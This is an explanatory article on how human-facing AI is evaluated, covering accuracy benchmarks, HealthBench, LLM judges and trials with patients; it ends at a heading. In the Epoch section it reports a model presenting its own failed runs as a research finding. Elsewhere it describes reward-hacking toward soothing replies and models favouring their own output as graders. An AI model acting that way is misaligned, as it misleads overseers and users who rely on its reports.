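# Evaluation metrics for human-facing AI: task accuracy, preference ratings and outcome measures

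## Three ways to judge an AI system that people use

Human-facing AI is software that deals with people directly in ordinary language, such as chatbots, tutors, advisers and companions. Most now run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Developers, researchers and regulators can judge these systems in broadly three ways. They can check whether a system's answers are right (task accuracy), ask people whether they like the answers (preference ratings), or look at what happens to the people who use it (outcome measures).

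In an invented example, a woman notices three days after a long flight that her left calf is swollen and sore. She describes it to a chatbot and asks whether to see a doctor or wait. In a friendly reply, the chatbot suggests that she has probably pulled a muscle and goes through some stretches. Near the end, it adds that swelling in one leg after a flight can also mean a blood clot, so a doctor should look at it today.

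A physician who marks this reply against the criterion "advises same-day medical assessment" will pass it. The woman gives it a thumbs up because it was kind and calmed her down. Two weeks later a researcher calls and learns that she did the stretches, stayed at home and ended up in hospital with a clot. Suppose instead that the chatbot had bluntly told her to get the leg examined that day and said little else. The physician would pass that reply too. The woman would find it cold and give it a thumbs down, but she would go, and the clinic would treat the clot early. The two replies score the same on task accuracy, and the woman gives the higher rating to the one that leaves her worse off.

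Outcomes can also mislead, as the same story shows. If her calf pain really came from a pulled muscle, she would have been fine even if the reply had never mentioned clots. One person's outcome depends a good deal on luck, so an evaluator has to follow many people and compare them with others.

### What each measure needs, and the best case for it

Task accuracy is the share of tasks on which a system's answer matches an agreed key or meets an expert's criteria. Someone has to decide beforehand what counts as a right answer, but the test then costs little to run, and anyone who doubts the result can repeat it. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a rule for scoring them. It used up to 1,000 items from each and excluded benchmarks that needed human graders. No study of users could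 test so many models on so many items. Ehud Reiter, an Aberdeen computer scientist and a leading critic of relying on test sets, still credits them with driving progress in speech recognition and machine translation in *We Should Evaluate Real-World Impact* (2025).

A preference rating is a user's or rater's judgment of a response, given as a choice between two responses, a thumbs up or down, or a point on a scale. It requires only a willing rater. If the woman had asked whether to confront a friend who had stopped answering her messages, nobody could have written an answer key, but she could still have judged whether the reply was useful to her. She also knows things about the friendship that no expert knows. Better models have strengthened the case for ratings, because the older way to evaluate open-ended text was to compare it with something a person had written. Reiter (2026) points out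 in *NLG Evaluation*, a short history of how researchers test text-generating systems, that this comparison makes little sense once the machine's text may be better than the human reference.

An outcome measure assesses a person's wellbeing (usually by questionnaire), learning, decisions or behaviour after they use the system. Researchers have to contact the person afterwards, and preferably before as well. The argument for this kind of measure is that it comes closest to what matters, since the woman consulted the chatbot because she wanted her leg to get better. Researchers in the field also use it least. In a 2025 survey, Reiter searched the 105,850 papers in the main archive of language-technology research and found 45 with quantitative data on the real-world effect of a deployed system. Allowing for papers that his keywords missed, he estimated the true share at about 0.1%. Such studies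 are expensive, take months, and often need a partner organisation willing to deploy the system.

If the three scores nearly always agreed, evaluators could use whichever was cheapest to collect. The best older evidence on whether they agree comes from ordinary software. For *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures* (2007), Hornbæk and Law obtained the raw data of 73 studies of user interfaces. They found a correlation of .164 between effectiveness (for example, how few errors people made) and satisfaction, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. At that level, one measure accounts for under 3% of the variation in the other. An earlier review of 57 studies by Nielsen and Levy found closer agreement: in about three quarters of them, users preferred the interface with which they performed better. The two findings are compatible, because users as a group may prefer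 the better of two designs even if an individual's satisfaction is almost unrelated to whether that person succeeded. The interfaces in the 2007 analysis come from papers published from 2003 to 2005, and most of the research teams that Hornbæk and Law approached never supplied data, so the exact figure should not be applied to chatbots, but it is reason enough not to assume that the scores agree.

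### Some terms of measurement

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what its makers say it measures. A spelling test, for example, has little construct validity as a measure of intelligence. BBQ-accuracy, a score meant to capture social bias in a model's answers, is a less obvious case. A valid bias score should rank models much as other bias benchmarks do, but Desai and colleagues found that BBQ-accuracy's rankings were closer to those of reasoning benchmarks, so a model may score well mainly because it reasons well. BBQ-accuracy is often the only bias benchmark that developers report when they release a commercial model. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmark papers in *Measuring what Matters* and found that 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity.

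A reliable measure gives the same result when repeated under the same conditions. It can still be wrong, like a bathroom scale that always reads four kilos too heavy. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so one model's scores can vary between tests. *evalci* (2026), which describes a statistics tool for evaluators, notes that this variation can be larger than the published gap between two different models. Human judges vary too. When two of Bean and colleagues' expert reviewers coded the same papers, their agreement averaged .524 on a kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is complete agreement.

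A confidence interval shows how far a score might be off through the luck of which questions, or which people, ended up in the sample. For a test marked right or wrong, with a share $p$ correct out of $n$ independent questions, the usual 95% interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A chatbot that gets 80 questions out of 100 right has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 72% to 88%. If evaluators repeatedly drew new questions and computed the interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compares two fictional models to show why this matters. On a mathematics test of 5,000 questions, one model leads by 2.5 points, with an interval from 1.2 to 3.8. On a coding test of 164 questions, the other leads by 3.1 points, but the interval runs from a 7.2-point lead to a 1.0-point deficit, so this larger lead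 may be noise. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 16.0% of papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The interval accounts only for chance in which questions were sampled, so a narrow interval does not make a score valid.

Random assignment deals with a different problem, that people who choose to use a system differ from people who do not. If chance decides who gets the system, an experimenter can attribute later differences between the groups to it, within the margin of luck. Reiter describes a trial of a program his team built to write personalised letters urging smokers to quit. The team recruited 2,553 smokers and randomly assigned them to receive the personalised letter, a standard letter, or a note thanking them for taking part. Six months later the team asked who had stopped and checked the answers with a saliva test. The standard letter had the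 highest quit rate, though not by a statistically significant margin, and the personalised letters showed no benefit. Without the other two groups, the team could have counted everyone who quit after receiving a personalised letter as a success for the program.

Much of what evaluators record is a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what they care about. *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (2026) comes from researchers who study voice assistants for older adults and who used to count interactions as a sign of success. They came to doubt this measure because an ideal assistant might meet a person's needs with hardly any effort from that person, and would then score badly.

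Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target. Suppose a tutoring company starts paying its designers by the number of lessons that pupils finish. Finished lessons may have tracked learning well enough before, but now the designers have a reason to make lessons short and easy. Reiter holds that outcome measures escape the law because they directly measure what matters. That seems true only if the outcome is good for the person in question, and somebody has to make that case each time. One of Reiter's examples is an online shop that randomly assigned 88,106 visitors to see reviews in either a generic or a customised machine translation, and found that the customised version raised the rate of purchases by 8.7%. The shop wants sales, but for a shopper who did not need the item, a sale is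 at best a proxy for a good outcome.

### Ratings as a training target

The law applies directly to chatbots because developers use preference ratings to build them as well as to test them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, describes the process. Developers first train a language model to respond to users' questions and collect people's preferences among its answers. They use these preferences to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people would rate an answer. This step commonly uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns pairwise choices into scores. Developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers earn higher predicted ratings.

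Some newer methods drop the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on people's choices, but the target is still human preference. Early in training, answers with a higher predicted rating tend to be better. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how this changes once training pushes the model towards kinds of answer the raters never saw, where the score depends mostly on surface features that had only correlated with quality. The woman with the sore calf gave a thumbs up to the soothing reply, and a reward model fitted to many ratings like hers would steer a chatbot towards soothing replies.

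### PARADISE: satisfaction as the final standard in 1997

Predicting what users will like is an older idea than the language model. In 1997 Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed a way to score the telephone systems of the day, which took spoken questions about such things as train times. Their problem was that the available measures conflicted. A system that double-checks everything makes fewer mistakes and takes longer, and nobody had a principled rate of exchange between the two. Their formula supplies one:

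$$\text{Performance} = \alpha\, N(\kappa) - \sum_i w_i\, N(c_i)$$

Here $\kappa$ measures task success. The evaluator lists the facts that the caller and system should exchange (departure city, arrival city, part of the day, departure time), compares them with the facts they did exchange, and corrects for chance: $\kappa = (P(A) - P(E))/(1 - P(E))$, where $P(A)$ is the observed share of matches and $P(E)$ is the share expected by chance. Each $c_i$ is a measure that counts against the system, such as the number of utterances in the dialogue, or the number of "repair" utterances that clear up misunderstandings. The function $N$ expresses each quantity in standard deviations from its average, so that measures on different scales can be compared. Callers rate their satisfaction, and a regression finds the weights $\alpha$ and $w_i$ that best predict the ratings.

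Walker and colleagues illustrate the method with made-up data. Sixteen callers are split at random between agent A, which stops to confirm each detail, and agent B, which includes its confirmation in the next question. A is more accurate, with an average $\kappa$ of .83 against .66. But its calls average 27 repair utterances against B's 10, and its callers' mean satisfaction is 2 against 3.5. The regression gives success a weight of .40 and repairs a weight of .78. The number of utterances drops out because it largely duplicates the repairs. B's overall score is .44 and A's is −.44, though Walker and colleagues note that with so few callers the difference is only a trend.

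So the agent that got more journeys right came second. PARADISE counts task success only as much as it adds to user satisfaction, which Walker and colleagues use to validate every other measure. The formula doesn't include whether the traveller caught the train. They also note that once the weights are known, the formula can predict ratings, so nobody needs to collect them. That makes PARADISE something like a hand-built forerunner of the reward model. However, it depended on a short list of facts to exchange, which a conversation about a silent friend doesn't have. *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), a review of the field, reports that evaluators use PARADISE much less now that chatbots have grown more complex.

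### Testing conversation as an intervention

Discussing a friendship with a chatbot every evening for a month is more likely to change a person than calling to ask for a train time. In *Psychological Competence as a Missing Dimension in AI Evaluation* (July 2026), Economides, Sacher and colleagues argue that such chatbots are in effect "behavioral interventions deployed at scale", and that evaluators should therefore examine the interaction and its effect on the user as well as the model. They define psychological competence as the capacity to support a user's thinking, emotional interpretation and decisions in ways that suit the person and the occasion. They divide it into context sensitivity, emotional responsiveness, social cognition (the signals that lead users to grant a system authority), behavioural influence, and developmental sensitivity (allowing for children, older adults and other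 users who may respond differently).

Their main example is a quarrel in which a user assumes that the other person acted out of malice. One system agrees and recommends direct confrontation, while another acknowledges the hurt, keeps several explanations open and leaves the decision to the user. Economides and colleagues class the overly affirming kind of reply among failures that are "technically correct". That label may not fit, because a reply that endorses a mistaken reading of events is partly wrong, and an expert with decent criteria could mark it down. In that case, part of psychological competence is task accuracy judged by better criteria. But no marking scheme can establish whether the second reply leaves people better off, and the other person may really have been malicious. The proposal is conceptual and reports no data, and the checks it suggests for use before release (scripted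 scenarios, expert panels, language models as graders) are also proxies. Economides and colleagues accept this and present their framework as a complement to studies with human participants.

Treating an AI system as an intervention would mean borrowing methods from medicine, where randomised controlled trials are routine. Such trials remain very rare in research on text generation, according to Reiter's 2026 history, and evaluations that use medical methods sometimes contradict conventional ones. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) recommends following users beyond a single session to separate momentary relief from lasting benefit. For example, a user may feel much better on the evening a chatbot takes her side, but have lost a friend two weeks later.

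Researchers testing an intervention also need to check whether participants received the treatment at all, which ratings and outcomes don't show. In *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026), older adults talked repeatedly with a voice assistant called ARC and generally found it useful and easy to use, but the assistant left out required parts of the programme. If the researchers had measured only health and found no improvement, they could not have told whether the programme didn't work or the assistant hadn't fully delivered it.

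## Scoring answers against a key or an expert's criteria

To produce a task accuracy score, an evaluator chooses the tasks, decides what counts as a right answer, runs the model, grades its answers and averages the grades. GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, is a simple example. Each problem's key is a number, and the evaluator marks a reply right if its final number matches the key. Bean and colleagues found this kind of exact matching in 81.3% of the benchmark papers they reviewed, and 40.7% used no other scoring method.

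If $x_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score on $n$ questions and its standard error are

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i, \qquad SE = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

The standard error is roughly how far a score typically is from the model's true accuracy on questions of that kind. The 95% interval given earlier extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score. A model that gets 180 of 200 questions right scores 90%, with a standard error of 2.1 points, so the interval is about plus or minus 4 points, from 86% to 94%. Halving the interval's width would take 800 questions in total.

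Even on a test this simple, the score depends on how the evaluator runs it. The model in the GSM8K paper had a calculator, and a model without one may lose marks for arithmetic even when its reasoning is sound. Bean and colleagues also found that 21.1% of benchmarks ask for answers in a structured format such as JSON, and some models get the format wrong even when they can solve the problem.

### Rubrics and HealthBench

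Most health questions have no single right answer, so evaluators write a rubric, a list of criteria that each carry points. A prominent example is HealthBench, which OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released in May 2025. It consists of 5,000 test conversations, each ending with a user's message that the model must answer. According to National Law Review's *HealthBench*, 262 physicians from 26 specialties helped to define the criteria, write the rubrics and check the grading. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria. TechRound reports that a reply can earn up to 10 points for meeting a criterion and loses points for misleading advice. In an example from *HealthBench*, a guide to running the test, a reply about insulin treatment earns 5 points for explaining why the patient needs it.

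As HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) describes the scoring, the grader adds up the points for the criteria that a reply meets and compares the total with the maximum possible:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points for all criteria met, penalties included}}{\text{sum of all positive points}}$$

Suppose a physician wrote a rubric for the woman with the swollen calf. It gives 10 points for advising same-day assessment, 5 for naming a blood clot as a possible cause and 3 for asking about chest pain or breathlessness, and subtracts 6 for opening by reassuring her that she has probably pulled a muscle. The friendly reply gets 10 + 5 − 6 = 9 out of 18, or 0.50. The blunt reply, which meets only the first criterion, gets 10 out of 18, or 0.56. The two had tied when scored on a single criterion. If the physician had set the penalty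 at 3, the friendly reply would have scored higher, at 0.67. The weights are a medical judgment, and a different panel could reasonably choose others.

A model's overall score is the average of its conversation scores. Its standard error is $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of those scores and $n$ is the number of conversations. Using the number of criteria for $n$ would make the score look far more precise than it is, because a reply that meets one criterion tends to meet the others too.

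### The LLM judge

It would be slow and expensive for physicians to check thousands of criteria for every new model. HealthBench instead uses an LLM judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from April 2025, to decide whether a reply meets each criterion. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI found that the judge's decisions matched physicians' decisions about as well as physicians match one another.

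How good that is depends on how well physicians agree, and the obvious statistic, the percentage of cases in which two judges give the same mark, is misleading. Suppose physicians have marked 90 of 100 answers safe and 10 unsafe. A judge that marks everything safe will agree with them 90% of the time without having caught a single dangerous answer. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, makes the same correction for chance that PARADISE applied to telephone dialogues:

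$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each judge assigned marks at random in their usual proportions. For the judge that passes everything, $p_e = 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$, so kappa is 0. A second judge also marks 90 answers safe, but it catches five of the ten unsafe ones and wrongly flags five safe ones. It also agrees with the physicians 90% of the time, but its $p_e$ is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, so its kappa is 0.44.

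When nearly all answers are safe, a handful of disagreements can lower kappa sharply, so it is best to report the raw counts as well. Kappa also has several variants, such as Fleiss' kappa for more than two raters and AC2 for graded ratings, and they can give different values on the same data.

Clinicians agree only moderately on whether health advice is safe. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries*, a Nigerian study, raters' Fleiss' kappa for safety was only 0.44 to 0.50, lower than for the other qualities they judged. An LLM judge that agrees with physicians as well as they agree with one another may therefore still disagree with any one of them quite often. Some LLM judges agree poorly with physicians. *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots* used a model to rate 6,291 answers to rheumatology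 questions, and its agreement with physicians had an AC2 of only 0.38 (interval 0.21 to 0.53). OpenAI's check covers one judge on one set of rubrics, so anyone who writes a new rubric needs to repeat it.

Even high agreement among reviewers does not show that their ratings measure what they are meant to measure. *Safety, accuracy, information quality, readability, and supportive communication of LLM-based chatbots* reports a kappa of 0.855 for reviewers' safety ratings of answers about recurrent mouth ulcers, but cautions that this does not establish construct validity.

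### How models score on HealthBench

The Decoder reports that in September 2024 physicians could still improve the answers of older models by editing them. By April 2025, unedited answers from GPT-4.1 and o3, another OpenAI model, scored higher than physicians' answers. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that the average scores of leading models doubled within a year, but that their worst-case performance was a third lower and they remained unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information. A high average over 5,000 conversations therefore does not ensure that a patient with a blood clot will get a good answer.

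In 2026 OpenAI added HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 tasks for models that assist clinicians. Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) also collected answers from physicians in the matching specialty, who had web access and unlimited time. The best system, GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians, outscored the physicians. *Clinical Reasoning on HealthBench Professional* (Wizwand, 2026) lists its score as 59, against 48.1 for GPT-5.4 alone and 47 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. By July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 60.5, according to LLM Reference, a site that tracks published scores. According to the site, that figure should not be compared with Anthropic's own HealthBench results, because the two companies score differently.

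A score of 60 means that the replies earned 60% of the available points after an adjustment for length, not that 40% of the answers were wrong. Scores are adjusted because a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion, and the effect of the adjustment can be larger than the difference between two models. According to LLM Reference, GPT-5.6 Terra led the terser GPT-5.6 Luna in June 2026 by 2.9 points on raw scores but by only 0.7 after adjustment on HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations.

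Small leads, such as GPT-5.4's 1.1-point lead over Claude Opus 4.7, may also be noise. If scores on individual tasks had a standard deviation of 30 points, which is a guess, the margin of error for a score on 525 tasks would be about plus or minus 2.6 points.

### Physicians grading whole answers

A rubric can penalise only the mistakes its writers foresaw. Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) make this objection to HealthBench in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, arguing that there are countless ways to give bad medical advice. They instead had physicians read each answer and judge it as a whole.

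They assembled 222 questions like those people type into search engines, such as "How do I get rid of my headache?", covering internal medicine, women's health and paediatrics. Between September and December 2024, they pasted each question, with nothing added, into the public websites of four chatbots. Fifteen physicians graded the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot wrote each one. A sixteenth, Draelos, helped collect the answers but graded none. An acceptable answer had to be as good as one a board-certified physician would write. Anything below that counted as problematic, including a long reply that, like the friendly one about the calf, left a critical fact to the very end.

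| Chatbot (late 2024) | Problematic answers | 95% interval | Mean rating, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.6% | 16–27% | 4.02 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 22–33% | 3.81 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5% | 25–38% | 3.75 |
| Llama 3.1 (15 answers from 3.0) | 43.2% | 37–50% | 3.38 |

Physicians marked 5.0% of Claude's answers unsafe, against 13.5% of GPT-4o's. Several chatbots recommended giving infants water, which can kill them. The most common fault was failing to ask for essential facts. All four chatbots gave a problematic answer to "What should you do when you're pregnant and you bleed?", where the right advice depends on how far along the pregnancy is.

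On the overall rate of problematic answers, Draelos and colleagues found that Claude and Gemini each did significantly better than Llama, and that no other difference was significant. Their test treated the chatbots as if each had answered a separate set of questions. In fact all four answered the same ones, which allows a sharper comparison:

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

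Here $r$ is the correlation between the marks of chatbots A and B on the same questions. Draelos and colleagues report correlations from 0.26 to 0.38. Even at 0.26, the standard error of the ten-point gap between Claude and GPT-4o falls from 4.2 points to 3.6, and the gap becomes statistically significant even after correcting for six comparisons. The gap between GPT-4o and Llama also becomes significant, so the evidence for differences between the chatbots is stronger than the paper suggests.

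The absolute rates are less reliable than the comparison between chatbots. Only one physician graded each question's answers, so nobody knows how often a second would have disagreed. One person's strictness matters less when comparing chatbots, because the same physician graded all four answers to a question. There were also no physician-written answers for comparison. Draelos and colleagues acknowledge that the rate of unsafe answers among physicians is unknown, but suppose it is far below 5%.

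These results seem to conflict with HealthBench, where models were outscoring physicians a few months later. The two studies tested different models, but the grading method probably matters more. Under a rubric, points for the many good sentences in a long reply can offset one dangerous sentence, whereas a physician judging the whole answer can fail it for that sentence alone.

### A tie on benchmarks and a gap at work

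Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has used expert grading to test AI models on its own employees' work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing a graphic or planning a research project, and graded the results by the standards it applies to staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average. Testing newer models a month later, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

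This may be partly because a single score can combine different strengths. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, splits the index for the previous pair of models. GPT-6 Astra was ahead overall by 166 to 164, but behind on software engineering by 164 to 167. Hong, Burnham and Bye add that benchmarks are weighted towards tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models to do well on them. Models also did better on Epoch's tasks when the job was clearly defined. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

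If the November round had about as many tasks as October's, two or three tasks on which one model did very badly could produce most of the 17-point gap. The result also depends on how the grades are turned into a score. Neither model met the employee standard on any task, so a pass-or-fail count would give both of them zero. The Remote Labor Index, a test on real freelance projects, uses a pass-or-fail count in which human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. The highest automation rate in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* is 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5. An employer who must check and repair everything a model produces may care more about the pass rate, while someone who wants a useful draft may care more about the share of criteria met.

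Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a reason to be cautious about HealthBench, where GPT-4.1 graded its own answers along with all the others.

### Threats to validity, and remedies

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or close variants of them. The model can then recall an answer that it could not have worked out. Bean and colleagues cite an experiment in which scores dropped significantly when researchers wrote new questions similar to GSM8K's, a likely sign of contamination. They recommend keeping some questions secret and adding a "canary string" to the public ones. This is a unique string of characters that lets developers find the test in their data and remove it, but it works only if developers look for it, and it does not catch paraphrased questions. Secret questions work better, but they don't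 prevent a subtler kind of overfitting, in which developers keep whatever techniques raise the score on a popular benchmark. Another remedy is to use questions that nobody has answered yet. Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* discusses a benchmark of unsolved research problems in mathematics. This approach suits fields in which people can check an answer without already having one, but it has no equivalent for questions such as a parent's about a fever.

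Keys can also be wrong. If 5% of a key's answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score only about 95%, and a model that scores 99% has probably learned the mistakes. Keys also go out of date. In the rheumatology study, one chatbot followed its guideline documents and told users that no drug of a certain class was approved for a form of spinal arthritis, although regulators had since approved one. A key based on the guideline would mark that answer correct. The remedy is for specialists to audit the questions and for someone to keep them current, and outside reviews show that benchmarks need this. In one round of reviews, Epoch AI verified one of eight benchmarks, judged three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

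Saturation means that the best models score so close to the maximum that a test no longer separates them. On a 200-question test, scores of 98% and 99% differ by only two answers. According to FindTube's transcript, the host of the Epoch podcast estimates that most benchmarks reach this point within months and very good ones within a year or two. Developers usually respond by introducing a harder test, such as HealthBench Hard, or by removing tasks that models have mastered. Epoch dropped a chart-making task from its October study because Fable 5.1 usually completed it on the first attempt. These changes keep the test useful for ranking models, but they also hold the average score down, so it could stay flat from one year to the next even if models improve.

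Harder tests also worsen the last problem, that the questions may not resemble what users ask. OpenAI selected the HealthBench conversations partly for difficulty, as Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* notes, so a model's score does not estimate how well it handles typical questions. The choice of questions can change the result a great deal. In a study described in CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, researchers designed prompts to draw out misinformation, and experts faulted about half the answers. Draelos and colleagues used more ordinary questions and found lower rates of problematic answers for all four chatbots, though the models and grading scales also differed. Their sample still overrepresents risky questions, because they kept only requests for advice and left out requests for general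 knowledge. They apply Claude's 5% rate to the 43 million Americans who ask chatbots medical questions each month and arrive at over 2 million unsafe answers, which is probably too high for a chatbot of that quality.

Bean and colleagues recommend defining the full range of relevant tasks and sampling from it at random or by category. Of the benchmarks they reviewed, 17.1% used random sampling, 12.3% used only data that was easy to get, and another 27.0% did so in part. They give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on it will not predict how well the model handles large ones. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. For a chatbot, the natural source would be a random sample of real conversations, but these are held by the companies that run the chatbots and contain people's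 private medical details. Even a representative set of questions would leave out the user, and *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) warns that near-perfect scores on medical licensing exams do not necessarily carry over to real-world use.

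## What people achieve when they use the system

AI-alone accuracy is task accuracy when the model receives the full question directly, with no user in between. User-AI accuracy is the accuracy of the final answers that people give after using the system. It can be lower than AI-alone accuracy because people leave out facts that matter or ignore good advice. For example, a doctor who writes a test question about a swollen calf will mention the recent flight and that only one leg has swollen, because those details point to a clot, but a patient with the same symptoms may type only that her leg is sore and ask for some stretches. User-AI accuracy can also be higher, because people sometimes catch the model's mistakes.

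### Ten medical scenarios

Andrew Bean, who led the review of 445 benchmark papers, also led an Oxford experiment that measured both kinds of accuracy on the same medical problems. *Nature Medicine* published it in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, but the data are from August to October 2024.

Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. All three agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions each patient might plausibly have. The team then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model that searches the web before it answers) or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they would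 normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Participants imagined being the patient, chose a course of action and listed the conditions they had considered. Each person did at most two scenarios, and the team collected 600 responses per group.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
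| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the best course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks it | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they read the whole scenario, and in about 69% when a participant described it to them. The larger loss came afterwards, when participants included at most about half of the relevant suggestions they received in their own answers (34.5 divided by 69), even assuming that none of them thought of a relevant condition independently.

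Part of that second loss comes from the scoring, which counted an answer as right if it included at least one relevant condition and so favoured long lists. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and participants wrote down 1.33. But participants also did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random, since 38.7% of the conditions they wrote down were correct, compared with 34.0% of those the models suggested.

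The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (interval 1.45 to 2.13), which implies that somewhat under half of the control group's answers included one. This comparison is fairer than the one between participants and models because both groups of people filled in the same form.

The groups did about equally well at choosing a course of action. Overall, 43.0% of choices were right, compared with 20% for guessing among five options, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was. The models alone averaged only 56.3% on this question, so even people who followed them perfectly would have chosen wrongly more than 40% of the time. Llama 3's lead over its users was not statistically significant. The gap between model and user was therefore much smaller for choosing a course of action than for diagnosis.

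To find out what went wrong, the researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the relevant information, and in nine of those the participant never added more symptoms. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the model little opportunity to suggest anything else. The models also made mistakes. One recommended an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Thirty transcripts are too few to estimate how common each fault is.

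If missing information causes the first loss, a model that asks questions like a doctor should recover some of it. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app who had real symptoms. The study randomly assigned them to five versions of an assistant built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model from early 2025. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do, and the other four drew out more information before suggesting diagnoses. The assistant was counted as accurate if its five suggestions included the diagnosis the user reported getting from a clinician. The four interviewing versions were on average 27.57% more accurate than the user-led one, and each of the four differences was statistically significant. A fixed list of textbook questions worked about as well as letting the model choose its own.

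That is good evidence about the first loss, from patients who were actually ill, but it doesn't cover the second because Breda and colleagues scored the assistant's list and not what users concluded from it. The Oxford team's three models are now well out of date. The team expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but considered it unclear whether people using them would also do better.

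### Exam questions and simulated patients as substitutes

Recruiting 1,298 people is slow and costly, so the Oxford team also checked whether two cheaper tests would have predicted its results. The first used 236 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions, that involved the same conditions as the scenarios. The models' scores on these questions were largely uncorrelated with participants' scores. In several cases a model got more than 80% of the exam questions right while fewer than 20% of the people using it for the matching scenario answered correctly.

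For the second test, the team replaced each participant with a simulated user, a language model instructed to play the patient, consult the chatbot and then answer the same two questions. Across 300 conversations, the simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, well above the human figures. Their answers also varied far less than people's. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated users chose the right course of action or none did.

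A simulation that is too optimistic could still be useful if it showed which scenarios people find hard. For choosing the course of action, it did so only weakly. Among GPT-4o users, the regression slope was 0.33 (plus or minus 0.25), so in scenarios where simulated users scored ten points higher, real users scored about three points higher. For naming conditions, the slopes for all three models were close to zero or slightly negative. These estimates are rough because there were only ten scenarios per model, but they don't justify skipping tests with real users.

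### ChatBench: exam questions turned into conversations

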